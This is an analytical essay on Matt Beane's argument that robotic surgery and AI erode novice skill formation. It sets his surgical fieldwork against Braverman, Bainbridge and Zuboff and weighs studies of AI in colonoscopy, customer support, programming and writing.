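# Matt Beane's skill-erosion argument, earlier deskilling theory and his critics

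## Beane's argument and his study of surgical trainees

Matt Beane, a researcher at the University of California, Santa Barbara, studies how people work with robots and AI. He argues that these technologies let experts work without novices, who then lose the practice that builds skill.

The claim depends on a narrow definition of skill as the ability to get results reliably in real work, as distinct from knowing about the work. In an interview for McKinsey's *Author Talks*, Beane adds that the results must come under pressure. A medical student who can recite every step of a prostate operation knows about it but does not yet have skill at it. Skill formation is the process by which a novice becomes able to do the work without help. Skill decay is the loss of an existing ability through lack of use. Skill erosion covers both failed skill formation and skill decay, but Beane writes mostly about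 failed formation.

Deskilling means redesigning a job so that it requires less skill, whether or not the worker's own abilities change. Robotic surgery doesn't fit that definition because it still requires a great deal of skill. Beane argues that too few young surgeons have that skill. His evidence comes mainly from ethnography, the long, close observation of people in their own setting, usually at a few sites.

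### How the argument runs

Beane starts from what he calls the expert-novice bond, a working relationship in which a novice learns by helping an expert. In *Why the Expert-Novice Bond Matters in the Age of Intelligent Technology* (2024), an essay taken from his book *The Skill Code*, he says the novice usually watches for a while, takes on easy and safe parts of the work, moves to riskier parts under guidance, and eventually guides others. Surgeons call this "see one, do one, teach one". Beane thinks classes and manuals only prepare a person to begin.

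Much of this is standard theory. As *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* (2026), a study of software engineers, recounts, Jean Lave and Etienne Wenger argued in 1991 that newcomers learn a trade by taking part in it, first at the edges and later nearer the centre. Beane's own contribution is an account of how the arrangement breaks down, and it has five steps:

1. Novices learn by giving experts help that the experts need.
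2. An intelligent machine lets one expert do the whole job, so the help becomes optional.
3. Novices are slower and make more mistakes, so experts who can do without them leave them out.
4. Output rises now, because the expert gets more done without stopping to teach.
5. Fewer experts exist later, because the novices of today never got the practice.

Juniors can lose the chance to practise without anyone behaving badly. In *Matt Beane on the 3 Cs of skill development* (2025), a podcast interview, Beane asks when an expert should hand the controls to a junior who will be slower and make more mistakes. He answers "never", which pleases both the finance chief and the expert. The resulting lack of skill shows up years later, often at a different employer.

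Beane blames the loss of training on how people use machines, rather than on the machines themselves. His favourite exception to the pattern is bomb disposal, which he describes in *How can we preserve human ability in the age of machines?* (2024). Before robots, an expert in a 75-pound protective suit walked up to the device while the novice sat in a bombproof truck a hundred metres off, hearing a few words over a headset. After the PackBot, a small tracked robot with one arm, entered military service in 2002, both could sit in the truck. The trainee drives the robot while the expert sits beside them, watches the wider situation and asks questions. Beane concedes that the expert could as easily have taken the controller and left the trainee to watch. So the second step of his argument concerns what the machine can do, and the third is a choice that people could make differently. In surgery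 that choice is harder than his example suggests, because a slow trainee adds to the danger for a patient.

### The three Cs

Beane argues that building skill requires challenge, complexity and connection, which he calls the three Cs. Challenge means working near the limit of one's ability without going past it. Complexity means learning how the system around the task works, including other people's jobs and the equipment. He includes it because, he says, people who understand more of the system cope better when something unexpected happens (UC Santa Barbara, *The Code to Building Skills in Our Modern Workplace*, 2024). Connection means a bond of trust and respect between novice and expert.

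The third step of the argument, in which experts leave novices out, reduces challenge most directly, because a trainee who only watches isn't struggling with anything. The second step already reduces complexity, because the machine changes where people sit and what they can see. Beane (2020), in *Learning to Work With Intelligent Machines*, points out that a robotic surgeon can't see the patient's body or the robot for most of the operation. If a robot arm hits the patient's head, the surgeon won't know unless somebody speaks up. A trainee at a second console can't see them either. Some residents (surgeons in training) made up for this, often without the senior surgeon's knowledge, by taking technical questions to the scrub technicians, who watch the whole room.

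Connection is lost in the third and last step, and Beane thinks it is very hard to win back. He told McKinsey that a novice who has had no turn at the work can't ask intelligent questions about it and comes badly prepared to the next opportunity. The expert then trusts the novice less and is less likely to offer another turn, which weakens the connection further. Connection also matters for motivation, he says in unSILOed Podcast's *Episode 469*, because people want the respect of those who are better than they are.

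Beane arrived at the three conditions by looking for what the few people who had learned well in spite of new technology had in common. That is a sensible way to find a hypothesis, but it can't establish that all three conditions are necessary. Beane himself is not quite consistent about this. On the unSILOed Podcast he calls connection "strictly required" for healthy skill development, but in the 2025 interview he describes the conditions as idealized and allows that people can learn without them.

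### One operation, two ways

Beane's standard example is Kristen, a resident who takes part in two prostate removals six months apart. In the first, an open operation, she leads the eight-inch incision in the lower abdomen, clamps back skin and muscle, and has a nurse call the attending surgeon, the senior doctor in charge. For most of the next two hours, both have their hands inside the patient, with Kristen leading under his supervision. He lets her do a little of the nerve-sparing, the delicate dissection that can preserve erectile function. Then he leaves to do paperwork, and she closes the incision, letting a more junior resident sew the last line of sutures.

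The work needs four hands because somebody has to suction blood and move tissue aside while somebody else cuts, as Beane (2022) explains in *Today's Robotic Surgery Turns Surgical Trainees Into Spectators*. The surgeon therefore needs an assistant, who spends hours within reach of the procedure they are there to learn. Trainees also did much of the opening and closing, often with no senior surgeon at the table.

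Six months later, Kristen attends an operation performed with a da Vinci robot. The da Vinci, made by Intuitive Surgical, dominates the market. Its four arms carry a camera and instruments into the body through small incisions. After the team attaches the robot to the patient, the surgeon sits at a console perhaps fifteen feet away. He can hold tissue back and dissect it without help by switching two hand controllers between the arms. Kristen watches from another console.

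The surgeon could in principle let Kristen control one of the arms, but Beane writes that this never happens in practice. He could give her all of them for a while, but she would be slower, and the risk to the patient rises more than proportionally with time under anaesthesia. In an earlier article, Robohub's *Beyond safety* (2015), Beane recalls watching an expert remove potentially cancerous lymph nodes in ten minutes and, on another day, a resident struggle with the same task for forty. Kristen will be lucky to operate for fifteen minutes of a four-hour procedure, doing easy tasks such as cutting through fat. If she makes a mistake, the surgeon taps a touch screen and takes back the controls in front of everyone.

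Intuitive tried to help trainees by introducing a second console, which let a senior surgeon pass control to a trainee and take it back, as in a driving-school car. At the hospitals where Beane did his fieldwork, the extra console did not notably increase the time residents spent operating. This suggests that surgeons lacked a reason to hand over control, which better equipment does not give them.

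In Beane's telling, a three-hour robotic operation takes Kristen seven hours in her first job, and the patient loses about ten times the blood. Her case is safer to use as an illustration than as a data point, because Beane sets it in 2020 but includes a chief surgeon's verdict, that watching a movie doesn't make you an actor, that appears in almost the same words in the Robohub article five years earlier.

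### What the study did and found

The research behind the story is *Shadow Learning* (2018), which *Administrative Science Quarterly* printed in 2019. For two years Beane compared how residents learned open and robotic surgery at five hospitals. He then interviewed surgeons and trainees at 13 more top-tier US teaching hospitals. In the 2022 article he reports 94 operations and 478 hours of observation. The Robohub piece gives "close to a thousand hours" at the same number of hospitals, and ten interview sites. More interviews could explain the change from ten sites to thirteen, but not the difference in hours. The later figure of 478 hours seems safer because it comes with an exact count of operations.

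Beane relied on senior surgeons' opinions to identify successful trainees and did not separately test how well the trainees operated. At the interview hospitals, he spoke with trainees whom these surgeons considered high-performing and others they considered average, and compared how the two groups had learned. He calls this part of the study blinded, which presumably means that he did not know a trainee's rating during the interview.

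The comparison between open and robotic surgery is the best feature of the study's design. Residents also lack practice for other reasons, such as the cut in their working week from 120 hours to 80, which the Robohub article mentions. But such limits affect open surgery too, where the old way of learning still worked, much as Lave and Wenger's theory would predict. That way of learning mostly failed in robotic surgery, where the time residents spent actually operating fell ten- to twenty-fold at Beane's sites. He collected these data only on the da Vinci and mainly in urology, the specialty that had used it longest, so they describe a field that had already had time to adjust.

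The number of trainees who succeeded anyway is less certain. InsideHook's *Med Students Are Not Getting Trained Well in Robotic Surgery* reports that Beane told *Wired* that at most one in five residents at top institutions were succeeding. This is an informed estimate, and he did not present it as a count.

The fifth step of the argument, the later shortage of experts, should eventually affect patients' outcomes, but so far that effect is hard to see. Beane cites a survey of 50 randomized trials in which robotic operations had outcomes comparable to those of conventional and laparoscopic (keyhole) ones, and calls it "something of a miracle" that they weren't worse. He offers two possible explanations. The results of senior surgeons may offset those of juniors, or the juniors may be learning on their first patients after they qualify. If the second is right, some surgeons are acquiring their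 skills later and at greater risk to patients, but they are still acquiring them. Beane's 2024 essay also claims outside support, saying that *IEEE Spectrum*, an engineering magazine, "found the same" training problems in 2022, but he appears to have written that article himself.

### Shadow learning

A minority of residents became good with the robot, and Beane is mainly interested in how they did it. He uses the term "shadow learning" for the rule-bending practice by which some trainees gain skill when approved methods fail. In *AI is No Match for This Ancient Skill-Building Strategy* (2024), he compares Kristen with Beth, a resident at the same hospital who had the same attending surgeon, similar patients and the same formal training. The attending let Beth operate for ten to fifty times as long as Kristen.

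Beane found three practices among the successful trainees. The first, premature specialization, means concentrating on robotic surgery at the expense of general training, often from medical school onwards. Some students sought out research projects or mentors who could get them near a robot. Admired Leadership's *The Skill Code* (2024), a summary of the book, quotes an attending on a first-year resident who was already better than most sixth-years after a year or two in a robot lab: "it's like cheating, you know?" But if a surgeon nicks a vein or cuts into a tumour so that cancerous cells leak, the surgeon must quickly detach the robot, open the patient and repair the damage by hand. Beane's data led him to think that early specialists would not be ready to do this.

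Abstract rehearsal is practice away from the patient, using videos and simulators, in a profession that values practice on real patients. One resident told Beane that he had watched a one-hour recording perhaps 200 times. Simulator software often ran only on the real console, so trainees had to wait for an empty operating room, usually in the evening, and most hospitals required only about four hours of simulator practice a year. Rehearsal also helped indirectly, since a resident who handled the controls fluently might impress the surgeon and get more time on them. But it took time from other duties, and UC Santa Barbara lists patient rounds and lectures among the approved training that shadow learners avoided. Surgeons also tend to publish recordings of operations that went well, and some senior surgeons told Beane that the simulators had too few examples of things going wrong, although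 trainees most need to learn how to make an error and recover from it.

Residents also learned through undersupervised struggle, in which they operated near the edge of their ability with little expert oversight, although policy called for more. Some worked under star surgeons who were officially in charge of several operations at once and came in only for the hardest part of each. Others rotated to hospitals or departments with less robotic experience. Beane writes that attendings there took a urology resident's elite training as a guarantee of skill, were less able to notice lapses in the robotic work, and sometimes asked the resident for advice. Residents described these sessions as tense, and Beane credits the struggle with much of what they learned, though it put patients at risk.

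Hospitals neither punished nor forbade these practices. *Shadow Learning* links them to hyperspecialization in the profession and a supply of experts that shrinks relative to demand. The harm to other trainees is easier to infer than to measure. Shadow learners worked in relative isolation, so the average resident had little chance to copy them. Beth's case also suggests that surgeons hand over the controls to people who already seem able to use them. Kristen must therefore show competence before she gets the practice that was supposed to produce it.

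Beane borrows the sociologist Robert Merton's idea that people turn to deviance when legitimate means no longer lead to a goal that everyone values. His doctoral thesis, *Operating in the shadows* (2017), calls shadow learning "productive deviance" because others tolerate it for its results. He does not condemn shadow learners, but he advises hospitals against copying their methods uncritically.

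### When seniors learn from juniors

Experts also have to learn to use new machines, and their position makes this hard. *Inverted Apprenticeship* (Beane and Anthony, 2024), a paper in *Organization Science*, compares field studies of urological surgery and investment banking. Callen Anthony, of New York University, had watched bankers work with software that values companies. At one firm, junior analysts only pulled raw reports from such software and passed them to senior partners to interpret. In both occupations, senior people had full calendars, were long past the career stage for formal training, and had to avoid looking like beginners.

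The seniors responded by learning through the juniors. Beane and Anthony define an inverted apprenticeship as one in which seniors, through struggle and dealings with junior members, gain practical expertise with a new technology and keep their position. They identify four forms: seeking, stalling, leveraging and confronting. In seeking, the senior pulls promising novices away from their usual work early on, and everyone learns by struggling with the tool together. The book's example is a senior banker called Darren. According to Admired Leadership, only seeking benefits both sides. In the 2025 interview, Beane describes a fair exchange in which the junior shows the senior how to use the tool and the senior gives the junior more access to complex problems. In the exploitative versions, he says, juniors "have to pay double".

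All four forms let the seniors keep or improve their standing, although their command of the technology varied widely. Most of the forms undermined the learning of the most junior people, even though the seniors in these two occupations needed juniors' help with the tools that had changed the work. This complicates the first step of Beane's argument, that novices learn because experts need their help.

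## Braverman, Bainbridge and Zuboff on automation and skill

The best-known warnings about machines and skill came from three writers in the 1970s and 1980s. Harry Braverman, a coppersmith and steelworker who later ran a socialist press, argued in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974) that employers take the skill out of jobs to control workers and pay them less. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation erodes the skills of the people who must step in when it fails. Shoshana Zuboff, a social psychologist at Harvard Business School, published *In the Age of the Smart Machine* in 1988. She argued that computers replace bodily know-how with a need to reason about data, and that managers decide whether workers get to learn the new skill.

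| | Who loses skill | How | Why | What would prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braverman | Craft workers, later clerks | Managers take over the planning and split the rest into simple tasks | Employers want control and cheaper labour | Workers regaining control of production |
| Bainbridge | Operators of automated plants, and their successors | Operators watch the machine and stop practising | Designers automate what they can and leave people the rest | Regular hands-on control, or simulators |
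| Zuboff | Mill operators and office workers | Screens replace direct contact with the work | Managers want to replace people and guard their own authority | Sharing data, and the authority to act on it |
| Beane | Novices, who never acquire the skill | Experts can do the job without novices' help | Experts and employers want more output now | Giving novices real work beside experts |

*Inverted Apprenticeship*, by Beane and Anthony, does not cite Braverman, Bainbridge or Zuboff, though it does cite a 1988 essay on skilling and deskilling by the sociologist Stephen Barley. So where Beane's ideas resemble theirs, the paper gives no reason to think the three writers influenced him.

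### Braverman and the price of skill

Every society divides work among trades, but Braverman argues that only capitalism systematically breaks up the trades themselves. A tinsmith with a large order for funnels saves time by marking out all the pieces, then cutting them all, then rolling them all, but he still knows how to make a funnel. The employer gives each operation to a different person, who may never learn the others.

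Splitting a job into parts saves employers money because of what Braverman calls the Babbage principle, which the mathematician Charles Babbage set out in 1832. The employer can buy exactly the skill that each part needs. If one person does the whole job, the employer pays for the skill needed for the hardest part during every hour, including the hours spent on easier parts.

Braverman illustrates the principle with the early American meatpacking line, which had over thirty specialties and paid between 16 and 50 cents an hour. Only a 50-cent man could cut the most delicate parts of the hide. A 20-cent man pulled off the tail, and a 22½-cent man pounded off a part that gave no good leather. Suppose a batch of carcasses needs an hour of each task. Hiring a man who can do all three costs $1.50, while dividing the work among the three men costs 92½ cents, or 38% less, even if nobody works faster.

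Employers also want control, and Braverman relies on Frederick Winslow Taylor, the engineer behind "scientific management", to show this. A machinist of the 1880s read a drawing and decided for himself how to cut the metal. Taylor counted twelve variables in lathe work, such as the shape of the tool and the depth of the cut. He spent 26 years and at least 30,000 tests finding the best combinations, and put them on a kind of slide rule. His machinists then had to follow instructions instead of their own judgement.

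Braverman finds three principles in Taylor's system. Managers collect the workers' knowledge. They move the planning out of the workshop, which he calls the separation of conception from execution. Then they use their monopoly on knowledge to dictate each step of the work. Taylor openly said that his system would reach its full possibilities only when men "of smaller calibre and attainments", and therefore cheaper, ran almost all the machines.

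In his introduction to the 1998 edition of Braverman's book, the sociologist John Bellamy Foster lists the usual objections to it. Critics say that Braverman exaggerated deskilling, neglected the new skills workers gained, and ignored workers' experience and struggles. Others say that management has become more humane, or that Taylorism was a stage that industry has left behind.

Braverman had already answered some of this. Taylor claimed that his system raised skill, since labourers could now do machinists' work and machinists could become foremen. Braverman accepts that such promotions happened but attributes them to the growth of industries that needed foremen and draughtsmen. Recruits from the farms also had no factory craft to lose. He argues that over several generations the working class as a whole still sinks below its earlier level of skill, and people come to expect less of a "skilled"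 worker. He also thinks Taylorism vanished as a separate school only because all work design now rests on it.

The point about growth is good. The point about shifting standards is harder to accept, because it lets Braverman discount any survey in which skill appears to rise. The complaint that he ignored workers' struggles is a little unfair, since he reprints Taylor's account of a two- or three-year fight with the machinists at Midvale Steel. Taylor taught labourers the trade after they promised to work faster, and every one of them then sided with the machinists. But Braverman is interested in the fight mainly for what Taylor learned from it.

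Beane accepts much of this history. In Communications of the ACM's *The AI Deskilling Paradox*, he says that factory machinery made "specific knowledge and roles" disappear, leaving displaced workers with fewer openings and usually lower pay. He differs from Braverman about motive and who benefits. In the operating rooms Beane describes, the residents' lost practice is a side effect that nobody wants, and the surgeon gains from the machine while still planning and performing the operation.

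The Babbage principle predicts the opposite of what Beane saw. In open surgery, residents did much of the opening and closing while the senior surgeon kept most of the delicate dissection, much as the packers saved their 50-cent man for the best part of the hide. In robotic surgery, the senior surgeon, the most expensive person in the room, does nearly everything. Braverman's theory seems better suited to workplaces where a manager divides the work, and Beane's to professions where the experts decide who gets to practise.

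### Bainbridge and the operator who must take over

Bainbridge wrote about industrial process plants, with examples from aircraft cockpits. Designers of these systems may see the human operator as unreliable and try to replace the operator with automation. The operator is left with the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate, mostly watching the system and taking over when it goes wrong.

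Taking over from an automated system is difficult for someone who has only been watching it. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly with few adjustments, while a beginner overcorrects and makes the output swing around the target. Physical skills deteriorate without use, so a former expert who has been monitoring an automated plant may control it like a beginner. He also takes over when something is already wrong, which requires more skill than usual.

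The operator's knowledge fades as well. People remember best what they use often, and Bainbridge thinks operators learn how a plant behaves only by acting on it and seeing what happens. The operator can't make up for this by watching closely, because even a highly motivated person can't keep watching for more than about half an hour when very little happens on the display.

All of that concerns skill decay. Bainbridge discusses skill formation in one sentence, reporting "some concern" that automated plants, then monitored by former manual operators, were "riding on their skills", which later operators could not be expected to have.

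This remark anticipates the last step of Beane's argument, the later shortage of experts. It also explains why the shortage is slow to appear, since the plant runs well until the old operators retire. Like Beane, Bainbridge has doubts about classrooms, and she expects people to understand and remember little of what they learn there without practical exercises.

Bainbridge foresaw the eventual shortage of skilled people 35 years before *Shadow Learning*, but she did not anticipate Beane's account of how experts come to leave novices out. The operators she describes lose practice because a machine has taken over the task, whereas in robotic surgery a person still performs it and only the resident goes without practice. She does not discuss how experienced operators teach new ones, and she doesn't develop her remark about later generations.

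The main problem Bainbridge identified occurs in surgery when a surgeon who specialized early in robotic procedures has to detach the robot and repair an injury by hand, with little practice at open surgery.

Bainbridge suggests letting operators control the plant by hand briefly each shift. Where that would be "laughable", she wants simulators, though she notes that nobody can simulate an unknown fault. She therefore recommends teaching general strategies, and thinks it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then rely on them for intelligence. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, define an irony as a solution that makes a problem worse, and extend Bainbridge's idea to training and procedures in general.

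She also knew of a plant where managers had to be present on the night shift, or the operators would switch the process to manual. This seems similar to shadow learning, although these operators presumably wanted to use a skill they already had. She mentions workers who insisted on high pay after automation had reduced their jobs to monitoring. If they got it, their employers had removed the skill from the job without making the saving that Babbage promised.

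### A test of skill decay in colonoscopy

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked for this kind of loss among doctors. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera, and AI software can mark suspected growths on the screen. Four Polish centres introduced such software in late 2021 and then switched it on or off according to the date. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before and after the software was introduced. The 19 doctors had an average of 27.6 years' experience.

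The researchers measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous. It fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained after they adjusted for the patients' age and sex. They call the effect deskilling, but they were testing for skill decay, because the job still required as much skill as before.

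The main objection is that other things besides the software changed between the two periods. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London notes in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that the number of colonoscopies, including those done with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, which may have left the doctors rushed or tired.

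Budzyń and colleagues attribute the increase to Poland's suspension of its bowel-cancer screening programme in January 2022, after which the centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The figures cover only diagnostic examinations, so the doctors' total workload may have grown by much less than Osmani's numbers suggest. But the mix of patients may have changed, which is just as serious a problem because doctors can only find adenomas in patients who have them. Even with the software on, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than before it was introduced. That gap could be due to chance, or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas.

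Even if the software did cause the fall, disuse, which is Bainbridge's mechanism, would be a poor explanation. The doctors performed 648 of the 1,382 later examinations without AI, far more hands-on practice than she recommended. Osmani also doubts that clinicians with such long experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that they may have changed their habits. They may, for instance, have got used to waiting for the software's marks and searched less carefully without them. Budzyń and colleagues similarly suggest that reliance on AI leaves doctors less motivated and less focused when they work without it. Such a habit could harm patients, but it ought to be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

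A Norwegian trial gives some support to this reading. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before the AI and 27.2% after its removal, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Less experienced doctors found one in 31.9% of examinations before the AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% afterwards. After adjustment, their results before and after did not differ significantly, so the trial found neither a loss of skill nor lasting learning.

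Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary and disappear once the AI is gone. Their trial could have missed a modest change, because three of the seven less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. All seven had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial began, so it provides little evidence about people who learn with AI from their first day, who are closer to Beane's concern.

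In a letter responding to the Polish study, and published under the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) prefer the term "skill reallocation". They argue that doctors practise a task less when a tool does it reliably, and turn their attention to other parts of the examination. They recommend scheduled practice with the AI switched off, which is very close to what Bainbridge proposed in 1983. Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori replied that they had designed their study to generate hypotheses. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, cites only the Polish study as direct evidence of skill loss after exposure to AI. One study is limited evidence, and Beane's argument about novices doesn't depend on it.

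### Zuboff and the skill of reading data

Zuboff studied pulp mills and offices as they adopted computers. Experienced mill operators had judged the pulp by touch and smell, and could tell how a boiler was running by its sound. Then their employers moved them into control rooms, where they had to run the same process from numbers on a screen.

Zuboff calls the older ability action-centred skill. People acquire it by handling and sensing what they work on, and often can't put it into words. The control room requires intellective skill, the ability to work out from abstract data what is happening and what to do about it. Many operators found the change disorienting because they no longer trusted their sense of what was real.

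The computer can help workers learn, however. It *automates* when it does a task in place of a person, and *informates*, in Zuboff's word, when it also produces information that people can use to understand the work better. She thought managers often neglected the second because workers who understand the data can question their superiors. She recommended giving workers the data, the time to learn from it and the authority to act on it.

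Like Braverman, Zuboff treats managers' power as part of the explanation, but she thinks the same technology could leave workers more skilled than before. Beane is closer to her on this, as his bomb-disposal example shows.

For senior surgeons, robotic surgery largely replaces one skill with another. The new skill is only partly intellective, since the surgeon still guides every cut by hand and eye. It is probably better described as a second action-centred skill, exercised at a distance.

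Most of the residents Beane studied weren't getting enough practice to acquire the new skill either, so replacement is the wrong description of their case. The robot informates surgery quite well, through the second console and the recordings, yet most residents still did not learn to operate. An operator who has to interpret data may learn a great deal from better access to it, but a surgeon also needs time at the controls.

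Zuboff's terms fit the investment bank in *Inverted Apprenticeship* more closely, because the same valuation software informated the senior partners' work and left the junior analysts with a clerical task.

### Beane's warehouse research

Beane has also studied warehouses, where the jobs are much more like those Braverman described than surgery is. His CV, whose latest entries are from 2024, lists a paper under review called "Solve and Be Seen", on how entry-level workers develop skill while their employers introduce AI-enabled robots. He presented the work at a 2023 conference on the economics of robots, with the subtitle "How Workers in Deskilled Jobs Develop Specialized Skill".

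That subtitle implies that the jobs have lost skill, as Braverman argued, but that some of the people in them gain skill anyway. This is possible because a worker can learn more than the job requires. The main title suggests that workers do so by solving problems where someone important will notice. The research would count against Braverman only if it showed that more than a lucky few gain skill, and that the new skill brings them better work or pay.

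## Whether AI's productivity gains for novices are also gains in skill

The residents Beane watched gained very little from the surgical robot, but novices often gain more than anyone else from generative AI, which produces text or computer code on request. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, list studies of call centres, consulting, legal questions and professional writing in which less experienced or less skilled people gained most. They mention one exception, a trial among small-business owners in Kenya, where AI advice helped the stronger businesses and hurt the weaker ones.

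If these novices are also learning, Beane is wrong about much of the office work to which he now extends his argument. But most such studies measure only assisted performance, which is what a worker produces while using the AI tool. It can rise because the worker has become more skilled or because the tool is doing more of the work, and researchers can find out which by testing the worker without the tool.

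### Support agents with an AI adviser

The best evidence against Beane comes from *Generative AI at Work* (2023), by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, which the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* published in 2025. They studied 5,172 agents, most of them in the Philippines, who answered technical questions by chat for a large American software company. Between autumn 2020 and winter 2021, about two years before ChatGPT, the company began giving some of them an AI tool that read each chat, suggested replies and linked to technical documents. Its makers had trained it on past conversations, with those from top performers labelled.

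The company could not give everyone the tool at once because each agent needed a three-hour training session, only two people could teach it, and managers spread each team over several sessions so that customers would not have to wait. Agents in the same office got the tool in different months, so the researchers could compare those who had it with those who did not yet. Agents with the tool resolved 0.30 more problems an hour, up 15% from an average of 1.97. Managers chose the order in which agents got the tool, which could have biased the result, but 22 agents whom the company had picked at random for an earlier pilot made similar gains.

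With the AI tool, the least skilled fifth of agents resolved 36% more problems an hour, while the most skilled fifth resolved no more than before. Agents with over a year's experience gained nothing either, and the quality of their chats fell slightly. New agents started at about 1.8 problems an hour. Those who had the tool from the beginning reached 2.5 in two months, while those who never had it took eight to ten months. The researchers avoid calling this a "learning curve" because they can't tell whether the agents were learning or just following recommendations.

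The effects of such tools vary. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service in which AI improved how agents dealt with customers but not how well they resolved the underlying problems. The AI also disrupted the work of the best agents.

### What happened when the tool failed

The American company's tool sometimes crashed for anything from a few minutes to a few hours. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used the AI supplier's records of the largest outages to compare how long chats lasted during them with how long they lasted before the agents had the tool. During outages, agents who had used the tool for only a month were hardly any faster than before they had it, but after three months of use they were faster.

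The improvement during outages came from agents who had closely followed the tool's advice in their first month. Those who had mostly ignored it showed none, no matter how long they had had access to the tool. Ordinary practice is therefore a poor explanation, since both groups had spent the extra months on the job. But agents chose how much advice to take, and those who took more may have been more eager to learn.

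Other weaknesses are harder to dismiss. The researchers could measure only the length of these chats, and an agent can end a chat quickly without solving anything. Outages were also rare and didn't necessarily happen at random. The estimated time saved was 15 to 25% during outages, compared with 10 to 15% when the tool was working. Agents seem unlikely to do better without help than with it, so the chats during outages may have been easier. The result is still decent evidence that some agents learned something, but it can't show how much.

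This finding is awkward for Beane's view that novices need a connection with an expert, because these agents apparently picked up some of the top performers' methods from software. They had received little human coaching. Managers held brief weekly sessions and often just told an agent to bring down a poor number, such as the time spent on each chat.

The support agents still got practice, however. They followed only 38% of the tool's suggestions on average, and they had to write or approve every message and deal with the customer's reaction. They also worked alone, so no expert could displace them the way surgeons displaced residents. Newer AI agents that carry out whole tasks could leave a novice with nothing to do but accept the result. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less from such tools than from a chatbot, because users no longer have to work out what to ask.

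### Learning to program with AI

Their own experiment deliberately tested people without the tool. Shen did the work as a fellow at Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, and Tamkin is on its staff. They recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a library (a package of ready-made code) for running several operations at once in the language Python. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, and a randomly chosen half could use an AI assistant able to write the full solution. Then everyone took a 14-question quiz without AI.

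The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, a gap unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.01). Shen and Tamkin call this a 17% difference, although 4.15 out of 27 is 15%. In a chart published by Anthropic, the AI group averaged about 50% and the other group about 65%. The AI group was not significantly faster (about 23 minutes against 25), partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

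The gap was largest in debugging, or finding what is wrong with code. People without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, which is the kind of challenge Beane thinks people need.

How people used the assistant seems to have mattered more than whether they had it. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six groups:

| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
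|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it check and fix their code repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Got the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The last three groups averaged 69%, weighted by group size, about the same as the people who had no AI. They took only 13 to 23% longer than those who had AI write everything. This suggests that learning while using AI can take little extra time, but the groups are tiny and nobody assigned people to them. The two people who scored 86% might have done just as well without AI.

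The quiz is also a weak test of skill in Beane's sense. It involved no code writing and came straight after the tasks, so it mostly measured what people knew about Trio. Most participants had been coding for seven years or more and were new only to this library, so it is hard to infer from their results what happens to someone who learns the whole trade with an assistant.

Shen and Tamkin had difficulty keeping people from using AI. In the first trial run, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without it used it anyway. In the second, after stricter warnings, about a quarter of participants still did, and Shen and Tamkin moved to another recruitment platform.

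Most other studies that took the tool away found that its benefits disappeared too. Shen and Tamkin cite Wu and colleagues, who found that people wrote better posts and emails with AI but did no better on the tasks they then did alone. They also cite Wiles and colleagues, who gave AI to non-technical consultants for data science work and called it an "exoskeleton" because the added ability lasted only while they had the AI. The Norwegian colonoscopy trial found no lasting learning either. These results show that people gained little or no skill from using the tool, not that they lost skill they already had.

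The question is even harder to answer outside experiments. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that students scored much higher on assignments where they could use AI than on supervised exams without it. But exams also differ from assignments in format, timing and stakes, so the gap can't simply be attributed to AI.

### Where the tool stops helping

An experiment at IG Group, a British trading firm, gives a reason to doubt that unaided skill no longer matters if people will always have the tool. Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues (2025, *The GenAI Wall Effect*) asked employees to plan and then write an investing article for the firm's website, and randomly chose who could use the firm's AI tool. The 78 participants were 12 web analysts who wrote such articles for a living, 26 marketing specialists, and 40 technology specialists such as software developers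 (Rand 2026, *Gen AI Boosts Productivity, But Can't Turn Novices Into Experts*).

Everyone with AI planned about equally well, scoring between 4.05 and 4.18 out of 5. AI cut the average writing time from 87 minutes to 22, but the technology specialists, who had no background in writing, still wrote worse articles. They scored 3.42, while the marketing specialists scored 3.92 and the analysts 3.96.

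The worker's existing skill also affects assisted performance. *The GenAI Wall Effect* attributes this to "knowledge distance", the gap between a person's expertise and the task. Workers use some of that expertise to judge the AI's output. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, an experiment with 758 knowledge workers at Boston Consulting Group, AI improved results on some tasks and worsened them on others that seemed about as difficult. Novices are poorly placed to tell these two kinds of task apart.

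Iavor Bojinov, one of the IG researchers, told Rand that learning curves for new tasks can "become much shorter and almost disappear". He presumably means how soon people can produce acceptable work. Rand reports no later test without AI, so the experiment can't show that anyone learned to write.

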